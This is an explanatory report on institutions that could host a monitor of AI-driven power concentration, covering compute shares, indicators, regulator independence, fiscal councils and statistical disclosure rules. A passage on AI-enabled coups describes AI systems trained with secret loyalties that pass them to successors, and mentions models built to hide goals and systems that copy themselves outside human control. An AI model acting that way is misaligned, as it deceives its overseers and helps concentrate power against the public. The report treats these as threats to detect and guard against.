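# Institutions That Could Host an Independent Monitor of AI Power Concentration

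## What AI power concentration is and what a monitor would track

AI power concentration is a process in which artificial intelligence lets one actor or a small group gain economic, political, military or informational power at the expense of everyone else. The actors that matter most are AI companies, governments, armed forces and the people who run them. Competition authorities already study markets, AI safety institutes test models, and research groups count chips, but no institution has the job of combining such evidence and regularly reporting whether power is moving into fewer hands. A monitor would be a standing function with that job. Its host would be the institution that employs its staff, holds its data and answers for its findings.

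Power is already unequal, so a monitor would track changes in its distribution. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. It also reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors even when others resist. They consider power concentration extreme when AI enables an actor or small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

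An actor can acquire power through better AI models, through control of the hardware, or by combining AI with something its rivals lack, as when a government adds AI to an existing security apparatus. A lead can build up slowly, open quickly if AI starts improving itself, or change hands suddenly if someone hacks or seizes the systems. Disempowerment can be political (coups, captured regulators), economic (lost wages, dependence on one supplier), coercive, or epistemic (control over what others can know). AI could also entrench power by doing work that leaders have needed people to do, which would weaken two restraints on them. Rulers and chief executives have always needed generals, officials or boards who could turn on them, and ordinary people have had leverage because states and employers needed their labor and military service.

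This definition is good for deciding which scenarios count as extreme, but a monitor that waited for all three parts to be met would report too late, because nobody can undo disempowerment once it is entrenched in Stead and Hobbs' sense. The monitor would have to report acquisitions of power while they are still reversible, and accept that some of them will never lead to anything worse.

### Two routes to concentrated power

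Companies can concentrate AI power commercially through chips, models and markets. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop that begins with compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI. Compute yields better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Companies that also own cloud services, office software or operating systems can steer users toward their own models, and a customer who has built data, security and staff skills around one supplier will find it hard to leave. Even customers who can choose among several models may depend on a single supplier if those models all run on the same cloud or the same chips. Marciniak sees the greatest danger when four conditions coincide: people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its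 decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. A private company in that position is, in effect, governing. The article is a narrative review of mechanisms. It does not measure how far the process has gone, and it does not treat size as a wrong in itself.

The other route is through public office and the chain of command. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and argues that AI systems that obey one leader would remove that dependence. Someone inside an AI company could also train systems to be secretly loyal to that person, and have those systems build the same loyalty into their successors until loyal copies reach the armed forces. Or a few executives and officials could keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, hacking and strategy for themselves. A coup might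 not need a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes carried one out while other forces stood aside. All of these scenarios require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the analysis. Those involving loyal workforces or secret loyalties also require governments and militaries to have put AI into key posts. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them, which is some early evidence that secret loyalties are possible.

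The two routes can reinforce each other. 80,000 Hours argues that wealth buys political influence and that political control makes it easier to amass wealth and steer information, though the experts it spoke to disagree about which force matters most. Power may also not become concentrated. If progress depends less on expensive training runs and more on compute used while a model is answering, more companies might reach the frontier, and competition might keep strong models available to consumers. A monitor would therefore need indicators that can show decreases in concentration as well as increases.

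### Who holds the chips, the compute and the models

Manufacturing is the most concentrated stage. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI from public data, puts Nvidia's share at a little over 60%. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI measures the computing power of the accumulated stock of chips, while Stead and Hobbs measure sales revenue in a single quarter.

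Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It finds that Google held the most, thanks to chips of its own design. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. That figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), in which Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world total, leaving at most about 60% for those three.

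Owning chips and using them are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip):

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
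|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates the compute then in operation worldwide at very roughly 16 million, so the five developers were using under 40% of it. The rest went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and uses such as the recommendation systems behind social media feeds.

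That share could rise fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled. If the two companies started at 20% and both grew at OpenAI's pace, their share after *t* years would be 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which is about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration and adds that chip production would soon limit such growth. Developers can also gain compute by renting it from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data center belonging to its rival xAI. A monitor that tracked only who owns compute would miss the shift.

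Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Smuggled chips, which the ownership estimates leave out, may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and the median estimate would be about a third of all the compute China has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities held a shrinking share of the largest machines as companies' share grew.

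Models look more open to competition. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, finds that prices for large language models have fallen and that technological leadership has changed hands repeatedly, though it expects the risks from concentrated compute, data and skills to intensify. But access to the strongest models can be very unequal even when the market in released models is competitive. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted versions of its cyber-capable models for vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

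On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access on national security grounds, and two weeks later it allowed more than 100 "trusted" American organizations to use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Within a month, a company and then a government had decided who could use a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability. Both may have had good security reasons, but a monitor would still want to record who was given access, who chose them and how long everyone else had to wait.

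### What to measure, and who can see it

An indicator is a measured quantity or coded judgment that stands for something nobody can observe directly. The definition and the two routes suggest six groups of indicators.

| What to measure | Possible indicators | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute shares | Shares by owner, user and country | Public estimates; exact sales and allocations are commercially confidential |
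| Ownership and partnerships | Equity stakes, cloud contracts, revenue-sharing terms | Large deals are public; most terms are confidential |
| Access to the strongest models | Who may use which version, and how long before the public | Releases are public; internal models and customer lists are confidential; some government access is secret |
| State and military use | Contracts, tasks AI performs without a person, whose orders systems follow | Some budgets and contracts are public; deployments and command rules are mostly secret |
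| Surveillance | Legal powers, purchases, number of people under watch | Laws and some purchases are public; scale and targets are mostly secret |
| Checks on executives | Powers of courts, legislatures and boards; dismissals; officials replaced by AI | Mostly public for governments, though it takes expert judgment to read; boardroom evidence is confidential |

Commercial secrecy means that some of the figures can only be estimated. Chipmakers do not disclose exact sales for most products, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to divide that half among named companies. Estimates also depend on how compute is divided between partners. For example, when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, the compute could be counted as either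 company's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that such choices can shift a developer's total by 10–25%. Trade records can also point to smuggling. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

A monitor could not tell from customs records whose orders a military robot follows. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its systems to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. Secret loyalties would be even harder to find, since the institution using the system would not know about them either. Forethought proposes that auditors examine the models, their training data and the code that trained them. Without that kind of access, a monitor could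 report a good deal about companies but relatively little about the official route, which might be the quickest way to seize power.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Separate counts of chips and contracts do not show who has power over whom. The AI Power Disparity Index, which a group of researchers in computing and philosophy proposed in September 2025, is a design for measuring that directly. It treats power as a relation between two actors: A has power over B when A's wishes change what B does, or is disposed to do, in the direction A wants. The structure comes largely from the political scientist Robert Dahl. For each pair the index would record six things:

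(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

Bases are A's resources, such as chips, data or money, which have no effect until A uses them. Means are the ways A uses them, such as a contract or a law. Scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect. Degree is the probability that B takes one of those actions when A intervenes, minus the probability that B would have taken it anyway. Suppose A is a cloud company and B is a developer that rents from it. The bases are data centers and the means are contract terms. The scope might include which models the developer trains, and the degree would be how much more likely the developer is to drop a project when the cloud company objects. The cost to A is the rent it could lose by objecting.

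The proposal defines the cost to B in two ways. The text defines it as B's cost of complying, and the diagram as B's cost of refusing. A working index would have to choose one, because a high cost of refusing is a sign that A is powerful, while a high cost of complying gives B a reason to resist.

The design begins with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Four groups make twelve one-way relationships and 72 entries. The designers suggest that the technology sector might be split into ten actors, which would raise the count to 156 relationships and 936 entries, with more entries wherever a relationship covers several actions. Experts would have to estimate many of these because nobody can observe what one actor would have done if another had not intervened. Treating government as one actor is a more serious limit for a monitor. A president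 who uses loyal AI to escape the control of courts and parliament gains power within government, which the index would not record. The designers accept that no group is uniform and leave the final division open.

They would settle such questions by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds to reach a collective judgment. The first round would test the general idea. Later rounds would cover which actors to include, which indicators and data sources to use, how to handle gaps, and who should publish the results and how often. After each round, the facilitators would summarize the answers and send them back to the experts, stopping once the answers no longer changed much. Anonymity matters because the panel would include people from technology companies, universities, government and civil society, some of whom have power over others. It does less to address the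 problem that the monitored actors would help choose the measures of their own power.

All this belongs to an early stage of the work. The standard handbook on composite indicators, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, sets out ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Analyze how the variables relate to one another.
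5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how far the results depend on uncertain choices.
8. Go back to the data to see what is driving the scores.
9. Compare the index with other indicators.
10. Present the results visually.

The AI Power Disparity Index is still a design, with a framework and a plan for the rest. Estimating missing data would be unusually risky for this subject. Statisticians usually base such estimates on the cases they can see, but a government or company that hides its use of AI may do so because it differs from those cases.

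Scholars have also disagreed for decades about what power is, which raises doubts about whether anyone can index it. Some hold that the word covers several related things and has no single best definition. The political scientist David Baldwin has warned against reducing power to resources or to one number, and the index's designers largely agree. They do not aim at perfect equality, since a government ought to have more say over regulation than a company does. They would publish a profile of each actor, a set of scores for each pair of actors, and a written account of what the scores miss. This format answers the objection to a single number better than it resolves the disagreement over definitions. The index covers one actor's direct influence over another and leaves for later the power to keep a subject off the agenda or to shape what people want, which makes up much of informational power.

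The reply also has a drawback. The designers defend an index by citing the influence of the Human Development Index and the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of market concentration, and both owe much of that influence to being a single figure that a minister or a judge can quote. The designers model the work itself on V-Dem, which rates countries' democracy partly from expert judgments, and on the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report that they suggest as a possible home.

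## What a host needs: mandate, access, independence and staying power

A finding about AI power concentration depends on six things, and an actor being monitored can undermine it by removing any one of them. The host needs authority to investigate, access to data, people who can interpret it, freedom to publish, an audience with some duty to respond, and enough protection to still be operating a year after an unwelcome report.

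| Link | Test for a host | How a watched actor can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Does its statute, resolution or charter let it examine companies, governments and armed forces? | Narrow the remit; declare a subject a security matter |
| Data | Can it compel disclosure, or does it rely on consent and public sources? | Refuse, delay, or attach conditions |
| Skill | Can it hire and keep people who understand chips, models and government? | Cap salaries; leave posts vacant; hire its staff away |
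| Publication | Can it publish without anyone's approval? | Insist on editing reports; classify the evidence |
| Audience | Must anyone answer its findings? | Ignore them; commission a friendlier report |
| Survival | Who can dismiss its head, cut its budget or abolish it? | Do any of these; let the head's term run out |

Open attacks on an institution, such as President Trump's dismissal of the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, get the most attention. Leaving a post vacant or capping salaries can do similar damage without anyone having to defend it in public.

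### Scoring independence on paper

Formal independence is legal protection, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal. Actual independence is how far a body decides and publishes without interference. Political scientists have studied both mainly in regulatory agencies, which deal with the same politicians a monitor would but have powers it would lack.

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, built an index of formal independence from 21 questions about an agency's legal position. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. Gilardi averages the answers within five groups and then averages the groups, giving each the same weight. Suppose a parliament created an AI power monitor on these terms:

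| Group | Provisions and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Seven-year term (0.80); government and parliament appoint jointly (0.75); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post (1); no second term (1); independence a condition of appointment (1) | 0.87 |
| Board | The same rules | 0.87 |
| Relations with government and parliament | Statute declares independence (1); annual report to government for information only (0.67); the same to parliament (0.67); only a court can overturn decisions (1) | 0.84 |
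| Finances and organization | Government provides the money (0) and controls the budget (0); monitor decides its own structure (1); shares control of staffing (0.50) | 0.38 |
| Regulatory powers | Advice only (0) | 0 |

The five averages give a score of 0.59. That would put the monitor between Britain's Financial Services Authority (0.56) and the French stock market regulator (0.60) in Gilardi's data.

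The zero for regulatory powers is weak evidence about independence, since a body that only publishes can still be free of interference. Without that group of questions, the score would be 0.74. A bigger problem is that the two budget questions each count for only a twentieth of the total, so a body could score 0.90 even if the government could withdraw all its funding.

Gilardi admits that any choice of weights is arbitrary. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, instead estimated the weights statistically from the statutes of 175 agencies worldwide. The budget questions count for even less in their index, because an agency's budget rules are only weakly related to the rest of its legal protection. This is a reasonable way to summarize statutes, but it means neither index can show whether someone could deprive a monitor of funds.

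### Independence in practice

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether legal protection works by tracing the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe interference directly, so they combined two signs of it: how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government, and how quickly heads turned over in general.

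The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. A relationship appeared after controlling for the rule of law and for veto players, the parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs to act. With those controls, a one-standard-deviation rise in formal independence was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, had by far the largest effect. The finding on formal independence is somewhat fragile, since it falls just short of statistical significance if the six-month window is extended to nine or twelve months.

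If a leader used AI to escape the control of courts and parliament, the legal protection of a monitor of AI power concentration would weaken just when its findings mattered most.

Turnover is a crude measure, because a head who pleases ministers may also stay for a long time. Hanretty and Koop looked at the longest-serving heads and found no sign of subservience. In their cases, governments rarely dismissed heads outright and far more often declined to reappoint them. Portugal's government, for example, did not renew the head of its competition authority after disputes over antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. A single long term would give a monitor's head less reason to please the people who would otherwise decide on reappointment.

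*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) examined fewer agencies more closely, assessing 16 regulators on evidence such as partisan appointments, contacts with politicians and industry, and staff moves between them. It found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports that Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent in practice than in law, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecom regulator seemed less so. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a modest link between formal and actual independence.

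Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, and agencies active in European networks of regulators were more independent of industry. Agencies with little independence from politicians tended to be very independent of the companies they regulated. That may be tolerable for a regulator, but less so for an AI power monitor, which would be watching both politicians and companies.

Strong legal protection can also change whom politicians appoint. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) covers about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries. In the least formally independent fifth, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the most independent fifth. The pattern held after adjusting for country, agency size and other factors. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that politicians who cannot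 give an agency orders try to put allies in charge of it. A party tie does not prove that someone will obey the party, but the result is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's, because secure tenure protects loyalists too. A host's appointment process therefore matters as much as its rules on dismissal.

### Fiscal councils

Fiscal councils are a closer comparison for a monitor than regulators are, because they judge the governments that pay for them, while regulators mostly police companies. Fiscal councils are usually small groups of economists who check the forecasts and costs in a budget before parliament votes on it, and most cannot block it.

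Hungary passed a law creating an independent fiscal council in November 2008, during a financial crisis. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits 2011), written by the council's former chair, describes what happened. The president, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office nominated the three members. Parliament elected them unanimously, although the main opposition party had not supported the law. The council had its own staff and began work in 2009. Officials then denied it some information, and it faced the threat of a large budget cut. At the end of 2010, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, it lost all its funding and technical staff, and its remit shrank.

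Kopits has a stake in this account, but *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), a post on the economist's blog Mainly Macro, also concluded that the government had "effectively abolished" the council. László Domokos, then head of the State Audit Office, wrote that the reforms had strengthened the council's mandate. There is some truth in both views. According to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*, the new constitution required the council's consent before a budget could go to parliament, a power that the EU criticized as a veto over elected legislators. But Kopits reports that the members were now unpaid and part-time, with no technical staff, which left the council much less able to analyze the budget.

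Venezuela closed its congressional budget office in 2000, after three years. Governments in Canada and Sweden cut their councils' funding or threatened to, and Canada's government also withheld data. More recently, an OECD review praised Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer but warned that long delays in appointing a permanent head put the office's independence at risk (Medicine Hat News, 2026). The interim head, whose six-month term was about to end, had commissioned the review. The OECD recommends outside evaluations for all fiscal councils, arguing that watchdogs should be accountable too.

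Most fiscal councils could easily have their funding cut. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) puts their median budget at around €900,000 and their median staff at 6.5. Some could not fill posts because civil service pay scales were too low. About half are forbidden by law to take instructions, and finance ministries often strongly influence nominations. Very few countries protect the councils' budgets by law, though Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances. Several councils belong to a larger institution, such as a national audit office. This gives them some budget protection and the credibility of the larger institution, but makes them harder for the public to recognize as separate watchdogs.

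EU rules also try to ensure that fiscal councils are heard. The European Commission (2026) lists regular parliamentary hearings and a comply-or-explain principle, under which a government that rejects its council's assessment has to say why. Councils have also begun to defend one another. When Finland's government drafted changes to its system, the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *Statement on the draft government proposal on the management of public finances* called for the new body to have full personal, institutional and financial independence.

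Kopits thinks public opinion and financial markets are a fiscal council's main protection. Hungary stood to save more than €1 billion a year in interest if investors came to trust its public finances as much as those of its neighbors, so undermining the council risked losing those savings. Investors would not charge a government more interest for closing a monitor of AI power, so the monitor would have to rely on the press, parliament and similar bodies abroad for protection.

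### Access against independence

Whoever holds secret evidence, such as command rules for military AI or a company's customer list, can usually decide who sees it. A company that gives a monitor access can later end the arrangement, limit its questions or insist on reading the report first. The monitor's staff have a reason to soften their findings if they expect to need access again, even if nobody asks them to. Government secrets pose the same problem, because the officials who grant a security clearance can generally revoke it.

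Compulsory information power reduces this dependence. It is the legal authority to make a company or office hand over data, with penalties for refusal. It works better against companies than against the state, since a government might have to enforce the demand on its own armed forces. It often comes with confidentiality duties, so the host may learn more than it can publish. An outsider is free to publish but knows less.

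A host can ease the conflict by settling the terms of publication before it sees any evidence. It can also publish a list of what it requested and what it received, so the public would know if a monitored actor refused a request or ended access.

### Open sources and AI observatories

A host without legal powers can still learn a good deal, as Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership show. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how far open-source intelligence, the systematic analysis of publicly available information, could help detect AI systems operating outside human control. Some of the methods would also apply to monitoring power concentration, though it is a different problem.

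Bollinger and colleagues identified 12 kinds of observable trace from existing research and 14 expert interviews, and rated each for feasibility and value. They rated procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor and of medium value. Spotting AI systems that copy themselves or make unexpected connections across infrastructure had high value but low feasibility, though regulatory access would make it highly feasible. The researchers conclude that open sources can complement closed ones but not replace them. Public data can reveal anomalies and strengthen the case for access, but companies hold many of the most informative logs. Outsiders may also see less as more AI runs on users' own machines. The ratings are expert judgments, and nobody has tested the framework against a confirmed case.

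One proposal is for an international monitor of linked national and regional parts, funded from outside the AI industry. Its proponents think philanthropists could fund it now. It would resemble an AI observatory, an institution that tracks AI systems in use, assesses their effects and publishes the evidence. HIIG's *Algorithms under scrunity*, an article from a Berlin institute for internet research, compares observatories to the public health bodies that track disease. Existing observatories include a university-led Canadian network and a Brazilian one that is part of the national AI plan.

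HIIG argues that nobody can suppress an observatory's findings, whereas companies can withhold audits they commission. This seems too optimistic. HIIG itself warns that government or corporate funding can lead observatories to soften criticism, and that many have precarious budgets. It recommends funding through intermediaries such as research councils, a legal right to data, and formal channels into policymaking. Most of its examples concern harm to individuals, such as discrimination in hiring, lending and welfare. A monitor of power concentration would have to focus more on who controls the systems.

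### Should a government host the monitor?

The best reason for a government host is that only a state can legally compel companies to open their files. A legislature can also give a monitor democratic legitimacy. HIIG accepts that observatories have no direct democratic mandate and that critics can call their reliance on expertise elitist.

Advocates can also argue, with less certainty, that public money is more stable than grants. In an OECD survey summarized in CommBox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, 88% of regulators received their budgets one year at a time. Private hosts may have the same problem, since many nonprofits also depend on government funding, as the US aid cuts of 2025 showed.

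The main objection to a government host is that the monitor would have to watch governments too. A government could direct its monitor toward companies that oppose it and away from its own use of AI. If a government captured the monitor, reassuring reports might be worse than no reports, because people would trust them.

Fiscal councils show that a public body can criticize the government that funds it. The US Congressional Budget Office earned its reputation by being equally critical of administrations from both parties. But Kopits estimates that a new council may need one or two changes of government to prove itself, and AI could shift power faster than that.

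The choice of host depends largely on whether concentrated power seems more dangerous in the hands of companies or of the state. A government host has the strongest tools for monitoring companies, although a state that buys its AI from two or three suppliers may be reluctant to embarrass them. Those tools are least reliable when the state itself is gaining power, and an outside host with only public records might then be able to publish what a government host could not.

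## National statistical agencies

National statistical agencies already compel companies to hand over data, and they regularly publish figures that embarrass the governments that fund them. Both practices would help them host a monitor of AI power concentration. The main drawback is confidentiality law, which usually forbids an agency to publish anything that reveals an individual company's business, while a monitor would often need to name the company.

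### How official statistics are made

An agency needs legal authority to collect data. In the United States, Title 13 of the federal code authorizes the Census Bureau to run an economic census every five years, and companies have to respond. The bureau sends questionnaires, follows up with companies that do not reply, checks the answers for errors and totals them by industry and region. Agencies can also use records held by other public offices, such as tax returns and customs declarations.

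Compulsory response matters because a company with something to hide would otherwise be among the first to decline. But Title 13 fines a company at most $500 for refusing to answer and $10,000 for knowingly giving a false answer, which is too little to deter a large AI company. In practice, agencies rely heavily on cooperation, which they get by promising that nobody outside the agency will see an individual company's answers.

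Agencies announce their release dates well in advance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures employment and prices, publishes a calendar for its monthly reports, so a government could not hold back a bad jobs figure until after an election without people noticing. A monitor could do the same at almost no cost.

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) sets the international standard. European statisticians adopted the first version in 1991, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. Four of the ten principles bear directly on a monitor:

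- Agencies choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations" (Principle 2).
- They may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures (Principle 4).
- They may draw on any type of source, including administrative records (Principle 5).
- They keep data about individual people and companies strictly confidential and use it only for statistics (Principle 6).

No organization enforces the principles, so they work mainly as a standard that critics can cite. Principle 6 also limits how a monitor inside an agency could use its evidence. The monitor could not, for example, pass a chipmaker's answers to a competition authority building a case against the company.

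### What agencies measure about AI

The Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The latest share of all businesses using AI is 24.6%, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports annually on AI use by enterprises with at least ten employees. About 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The share was 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu.

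| Businesses | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| All US employers | September 21 – October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| US, 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 | 40.7% |
| US, 1–4 employees | Average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 | 23.3% |
| EU, 10 or more employees | 2025 | 20.0% |

The American and European figures are not strictly comparable, since the surveys cover different businesses and the US one asks only about the previous two weeks. Counting firms also understates how much of the economy uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms were using AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

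The wording of the US question has changed twice in a year. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it then began asking about any business function. Among the largest firms, about 12% said yes under the old wording in September 2025 and about 30% under the new wording by February 2026, so the two series cannot be joined. On October 19, 2026, the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because a presidential executive order had changed the government's terminology. Willison, who noticed the change, hopes that the explanation in brackets will prevent confusion. Even if it does, a president's choice of terms has changed a survey question, and under Principle 2 that wording would be left to statisticians.

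These surveys measure AI adoption but provide almost no information about who controls the technology. The headline figure of 24.6% for American businesses would be the same whether those using AI all bought it from one company or from fifty. Eurostat's breakdown by purpose has the same limitation. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 11.8% of EU businesses used AI to analyze written language and 9.5% used it to create images, video or audio, but these figures don't show whose systems they used.

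Official requests for more data have mostly concerned jobs. The White House AI Action Plan (2025) asked BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study how AI affects employment and wages. Spending data would come closer to measuring dependence on suppliers, but the Census Bureau proposed dropping the question on software spending from its main annual business survey. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged the bureau to keep that question and add one about AI spending.

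Statistical agencies know how to measure market concentration. The Census Bureau has long used the economic census to calculate the share of each industry's output that comes from its 4, 8, 20 and 50 largest companies. For manufacturing, it also publishes the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. A monitor could ask for the same figures for AI chips, cloud computing and AI models, if the agency defined those industries narrowly enough. If AI developers were classified under software publishing, for example, the figures would combine them with thousands of companies that make other products.

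### Why the most concentrated markets are hard to publish

Publishing a market's total sales can reveal the sales of its largest company. The second-largest company can subtract its own sales from the total to get an upper estimate of the largest company's. If the rest of the market is tiny, the estimate will be very close.

Agencies guard against this with the p-percent rule. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to the methods, states it as follows. Let *X* be the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the two largest contributions. The agency withholds the total if

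*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

In other words, everyone outside the top two must together contribute at least *p* percent as much as the leader. With *p* = 10, the rule works like this:

| Contributions | Total minus two largest | 10% of largest | Decision | Second company's estimate of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 15, 5 | 5 | 8 | Suppress | 85 (6% too high) |
| 40, 30, 30 | 30 | 4 | Publish | 70 (75% too high) |
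| 50, 50 | 0 | 5 | Suppress | 50 (exact) |
| 80, and twenty of 1 each | 19 | 8 | Publish | 99 (24% too high) |

An agency using this rule can never publish the total for a market with only one or two companies, and often can't for a market with a dominant company and one substantial rival. For example, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of the AI chip market. With *p* = 10, an agency would have to suppress that market's total if the second-largest supplier had more than 8.7% of the market.

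The last row of the table shows that suppression depends on more than concentration. A leader whose rivals are all tiny could hold up to about 91% of a market before the agency had to withhold the total, because no rival knows enough to work out the leader's share. Suppression is therefore poor evidence that one firm dominates a market, and a firm may still be dominant where the agency publishes the total.

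Withholding one figure is often not enough, because a reader could recover it by subtraction. In an example from sdcTools, a sector produces 56,600 and two of its three subsectors produce 47,600 and 8,002, so the third must produce 998. The agency also has to suppress a second subsector's figure, even though that figure is harmless by itself. The Census Bureau prints a "D" wherever it withholds a figure to protect a company (*Economic Census Data Dictionary*). Wang (2015), of the Census Bureau, reported about one million initial suppressions in each of 18 sectors of the economic census. Agencies also keep their value of *p* secret, since knowing it would help a rival narrow down a withheld figure.

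Another method, noise infusion, adds small random changes to the data so that a total stays close to the truth but nobody can calculate one company's contribution precisely. The Census Bureau used both suppression and noise in the 2017 economic census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department told both agencies to prefer coarsening (rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges) and to use suppression only as a last resort.

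The government banned noise because of concerns about accuracy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had made people question whether they could trust the statistics, but accepts that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of published data. Critics expect that loss to be serious, and Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that many experts think the ban will lead agencies to withhold and group more data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been about to adopt noise, but says that grouping and rounding now let it publish more than before. A monitor would probably lose some detail, since an agency that cannot use noise has fewer ways to publish a total that one company dominates.

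The ban also raises a question of independence. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, describe a meeting in August at which Census Bureau leaders defended the balance between accuracy and confidentiality as a matter of policy. Several speakers replied that the agency's experts should choose the technique for striking that balance. Principle 2 supports their view. Leaked plans for the 2030 census, which Jarosz and colleagues cite, also gave the ban as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity.

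### Ways to publish more

An agency can ask a dominant company for consent to publish the company's figures. Some might agree, especially if the figures already appear in their public accounts. But this gives the monitored company a veto, which it would be most likely to use when its share was rising quickly.

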